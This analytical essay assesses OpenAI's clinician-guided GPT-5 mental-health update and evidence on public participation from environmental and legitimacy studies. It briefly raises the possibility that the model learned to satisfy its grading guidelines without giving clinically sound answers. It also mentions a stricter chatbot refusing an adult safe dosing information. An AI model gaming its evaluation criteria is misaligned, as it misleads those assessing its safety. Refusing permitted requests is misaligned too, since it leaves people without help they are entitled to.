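OpenAI measured the change in three ways. Clinicians compared more than 1,800 answers from the updated GPT-5 and older models. Automated tests scored the updated model and the previous GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. OpenAI also estimated how much less often, in real use, ChatGPT's answers fell short of its guidelines.

| Subject | Clinicians: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Automated tests: acceptable answers, previous and updated GPT-5 | Real use: estimated fall in answers that fell short |
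|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% → 97% | About 80% |

All three measures show improvement, so the answers probably did get better by OpenAI's standards. The size of the improvement is less clear. In the automated tests, failures on severe symptoms fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found a drop of 39%. The two measures used different conversations and different older models, which could explain the gap. OpenAI also trained the model on the same written guidelines that the automated tests apply, so the model may have learned to meet those guidelines without giving answers that a psychiatrist would find acceptable.

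The clinicians' percentages also lack a baseline rate. A 39% reduction could mean that undesired answers fell from 50 in 100 to about 30, or from 5 in 100 to about 3. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests, so the rates would not describe ordinary use even if they were known.

### How far the clinicians agreed

Clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Whether that is high depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Two clinicians choosing at random would agree 50% of the time if each called half the answers undesirable (0.5² + 0.5²), and 68% of the time if each called a fifth undesirable (0.8² + 0.2²).

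Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The kappa statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With 74% observed agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if chance agreement were 50%, and 0.19 if it were 68%. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair, but its announcement does not give the share of undesirable answers, which outsiders would need to calculate chance agreement and check that description.

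This kind of disagreement probably did not create the improvement, because random mistakes in rating both models would have made them look more alike than they were. A shared preference among clinicians is a bigger concern. Clinicians from the network had helped write ideal answers, and other clinicians with the same training might well prefer that style. People who have been through a crisis might find the same answers cold or too long.

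### What else changed at the same time

The clinicians' figures compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, so they also reflect the effects of every other difference between the two models. That autumn, OpenAI also added crisis hotlines and break reminders to ChatGPT, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models, and revised the parts of the Model Spec on delusions, self-harm and real-world relationships. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in September that OpenAI was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which applied safety guidelines more consistently.

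The clinicians may have influenced some of these changes, but OpenAI's figures cannot separate their contribution from that of its engineers. Doing so would require comparing GPT-5 with a version trained with the same effort and money but without the clinicians. If that version did just as well in blind ratings by clinicians outside the network, OpenAI's own staff could have written the guidelines. It seems more likely that the clinicians helped, because few engineers can recognise mania in a chat, but the figures don't test this.

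None of the three measures covers what happened to users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million by February 2026. At the same rate, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations. A better answer may have led some of them to call a friend or a doctor, while others may have asked a different chatbot.

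The February update describes new features and tests and reports that a California court had grouped together lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health, but it gives no figures on users' wellbeing. The number of lawsuits is a poor substitute for those figures, because it depends on lawyers and publicity as well as on harm, and cases can take years to appear.

Measuring harm would be difficult but possible. A company could release an update to randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart, as is common with software, and ask users who had agreed to follow-up how they were doing. Delaying a safety update for an experiment would be hard to justify, but if the company has to release it in stages anyway, choosing the order at random would not make users worse off.

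### What 300 environmental decisions show

Researchers have studied public participation in environmental decisions for much longer than in AI, and they have enough cases to compare decisions with more participation to those with less. One group built a database from published case studies of decisions such as flood plans, logging permits and waste sites. Three researchers read each case and rated how well different interests were represented, how much real discussion took place, how much power participants had, and how good the decision was for the environment.

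In *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019) found high correlations between participation and strong environmental decisions. Most of these largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for the public authority's own goals. Authorities that cared about the environment ran more participatory processes and also made greener decisions, so much of the apparent benefit came from those goals. An AI supplier would face the same problem in judging the effect of its consultations if its managers chose when to hold them.

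After this correction, giving participants influence over the decision still predicted a better result, as did proper deliberation, but simpler kinds of communication did not. The group's main analysis, published in 2023 and covering 305 cases in 22 Western democracies, had more favourable results. Discussion, shared power and representation all made a difference even after the same kind of correction, and shared power most reliably predicted a strong decision. More intensive communication was linked to better conservation but not to better protection of people's health from pollution.

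*Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?* (Rose, Newig and Jager, 2025) uses 303 of the cases and gives effect sizes that are easier to interpret. It scores each decision from −4, the worst realistic result for the environment, to 4, the best, with zero meaning that things continue as they would have anyway. A plan to restore a short stretch of the River Brent in London, which engineers had put in a concrete channel, scored 2.6.

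| Feature of the process | Change in the decision's score |
|---|---|
| More deliberation | +0.31 |
| An agency that chose the process more for environmental reasons | +0.28 |
| Stronger representation of conservation interests | +0.19 |
| More power for participants | +0.18 |
| Stronger representation of economic development interests | −0.18 |

Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation in one feature, with the others held constant. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average case and one that ranks above five-sixths of the others. A process that much more deliberative than average is associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, an eighth of the River Brent's score, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

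That benefit is modest, but it could be worth having on a decision that lasts for decades. It is about as large as the effect of the agency's own environmental motives. Rose and colleagues found no clear effect from involving more citizens, civil society groups or businesses. The opposite effects of conservation and development interests show that participants' aims made more difference than which part of society they came from.

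Rose and colleagues treat as their most striking result that deliberation had an effect of 0.53 for long-term problems such as nuclear waste, against 0.20 for short-term ones. The gap of 0.33 has a standard error of about 0.21, so it could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that deliberation helped overall and that nobody yet knows where it helps most. If the gap is real, it would be useful to know for AI, since dependence on chatbots may also take years to appear.

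The evidence has other limits. The scores rate what a decision required, not whether anyone carried it out, so they come closest to measuring an improved product and do not measure harm. The people who scored a decision had also read how participatory the process was, which could have influenced them. Researchers may also be more likely to publish case studies of impressive citizens' processes than of dull ones.

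Whether consultation helps also seems to depend on the conditions. Jager and colleagues found that involving citizens helped in disputes over where to put an unwanted facility, and that more intensive communication helped when earlier attempts to reach a decision had failed. In both cases, the authority probably needed something that only the participants could supply.

### Why participants' satisfaction is a poor test

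Many older studies judged participation by asking the participants. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, a US review of the environmental evidence, concluded that greater public participation produces better results on average but can also make them worse. Its largest source was a set of 239 cases coded by Beierle and Cayford, in which fewer than a quarter of processes based on public meetings and hearings were highly successful, compared with over 90% of negotiations and mediations.

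This very large effect may be overstated, because negotiators can reach agreement by leaving out difficult people or issues. Beierle and Cayford warned that such a process may look more successful to its participants than to everyone else. For example, the supplier would probably get a perfect score if it negotiated only with customers who liked the chatbot.

The review also describes studies in which stakeholders viewed participatory processes more favourably but did not behave more cooperatively. Langbein compared eight rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated with interested parties and six that it had written in the usual way. The 152 people interviewed rated the negotiated rules better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the science, but those rules led to just as many lawsuits. In another comparison, stakeholders in 20 estuaries with a participatory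 planning programme reported more trust and fairness than those in 10 estuaries without it, but they cooperated less in practice.

The estuaries in the programme may already have had harder problems, so the programme did not necessarily make cooperation worse. The review also mentions a "halo effect", in which someone who liked one part of a process rates the rest more highly. A participant who enjoyed the discussion may rate the scientific analysis highly without having checked it.

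The same caution applies to AI studies that ask participants whether a process was legitimate. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) compared its own method of gathering values with two votes on Polis, one of which repeated Anthropic's public consultation. Participants in the new process were more likely to trust it and to feel that their contribution captured what they cared about. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask whether the right people had taken part, or what the public thought of a model trained on the results. The finding is useful for designing a consultation, but it covers only how participants felt about the process.

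Random assignment can give stronger evidence about the quality of people's thinking. In one experiment described by the National Academies, Dietz, Stern and Dan asked people how much they would pay to plant trees that offset carbon emissions. Some only filled in a survey, while others first discussed the question in a small group. Discussion led people to consider more issues and rely less on their existing attitudes. The average amount they would pay stayed the same, so comparing only those averages would have missed the improvement.

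### Whether being heard makes people accept bad news

An organisation may consult people in the hope that they will then accept an unwelcome decision, and some evidence supports this. In a 2003 experiment described in the National Academies' review, Arvai told 378 people about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator on a space mission. They all read the same facts about risks and benefits, but some were told that experts had planned the mission, and others that public participation had counted as much as expertise.

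The people who believed the public had taken part were significantly more supportive of the decision, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. None of them had been consulted, and they were reacting to a description that an organisation could write whether or not it had listened to anybody. Greater acceptance therefore does not show whether a decision was good, and it gives companies a motive for participation-washing.

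The effect seems much weaker when people have something to lose. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance by improving their procedures. The main influence on acceptance was whether people got the outcome they wanted. In two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people also found a decision much more acceptable when it went in their favour, while having influence over it generally made no difference.

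These results are compatible with Arvai's. Few people have a personal stake in a spacecraft's power supply, so a hint about the procedure can sway them, whereas a household that has just lost its payment extension has more reason to care about the result. People may also judge the procedure by the result. Esaiasson (2010), in *Will citizens take no for an answer?*, kept an unfavourable decision the same and varied how officials behaved. The officials' actual conduct mattered much less than how fair people thought the officials had been.

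It is hard to tell from interviews whether people accept a decision because of the reasons given or because they got the result they wanted. The interviewees in *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) had taken part in AI-supported decisions through interviews, votes or both. They seemed willing to abide by a result they disagreed with if it felt justified and transparent. One wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass", but another admitted, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". People may sincerely believe that they care most about reasons and still find those reasons more convincing when they win. An experiment can detect this by giving similar people the same reasons but different results.

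The study closest to an AI company's situation, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), showed American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove posts from the site. The researchers randomly varied whether the description said that paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users had decided. Participants saw expert panels as more legitimate than both juries and algorithms, although the researchers had expected juries to rate highest because they are independent and represent ordinary users. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected its perceived legitimacy more than who had made it.

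A more democratic process therefore may not look more legitimate to a company's users. The result also does not show that experts make better decisions, because users saw only a label and a verdict and could not tell whether the experts had done their job well.

Organisations may have a better chance of gaining acceptance through what they do after announcing a decision. *It's Not Over When It's Over?* reports two large survey experiments with Swedish adults about school closures. The researchers considered how officials announced and explained the decision, whether people could respond afterwards, and whether officials did anything to reduce the damage. Such steps could make people see a decision as more legitimate, whatever had happened before it.

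For the supplier, this would mean telling customers why they were refused, letting them appeal and referring them to the debt charity. An appeal or a referral also helps the household in a way that a well-run meeting six months earlier does not. The meeting is still worth holding, because the supplier might have learned there that the text messages went unread.

### How well these findings apply to AI companies

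The environmental figures are not direct estimates for private companies, because the database covers public decisions. Rose and colleagues say they left out companies' one-sided self-regulation. Participants in their cases had a fair amount of power, averaging close to 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. In a typical company consultation, participants would score near 0 because the company keeps the decision. If sharing power accounts for part of the benefit, such a company should expect a smaller benefit.

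The decisions were also slower and more local. The average process took 45 months, and 95% of the cases were at the regional level or below. Residents know things about their local river that officials don't, and they have years to explain them. A laboratory that releases a new model every few months to users around the world doesn't have that much time or a single local community to consult. The electricity supplier, with its fixed territory and a few local charities, is more like an environmental agency than OpenAI is.

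People also do not agree on what makes an AI decision better. In the environmental studies, stricter protection counts as better, which is reasonable if the question is whether participation helps the environment. But a stricter chatbot might protect a teenager from dangerous advice and also refuse to tell an adult the safe dose of a painkiller. A score for AI decisions would have to combine several such aims, and people would disagree about how to weight them.

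The finding about motives probably applies more directly to companies. A company that invites 170 clinicians to criticise its chatbot probably already wants safer answers, and it may also spend more on engineers and testing. Researchers comparing companies that consult with companies that don't would have to separate the effect of consultation from the effects of motives and spending, and companies disclose much less about their motives than public agencies do. The results on acceptance also seem likely to apply, since the Facebook experiment, which took place on a private platform, found that agreeing with the outcome had the same strong effect.

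AI companies have a large advantage over environmental agencies because they can run experiments cheaply. The restoration of the River Brent couldn't be randomized, but OpenAI could train one version of a model with the clinicians' help and one without, then ask former patients as well as clinicians to rate the answers. It would still have to follow up with users to learn whether either version helped them.
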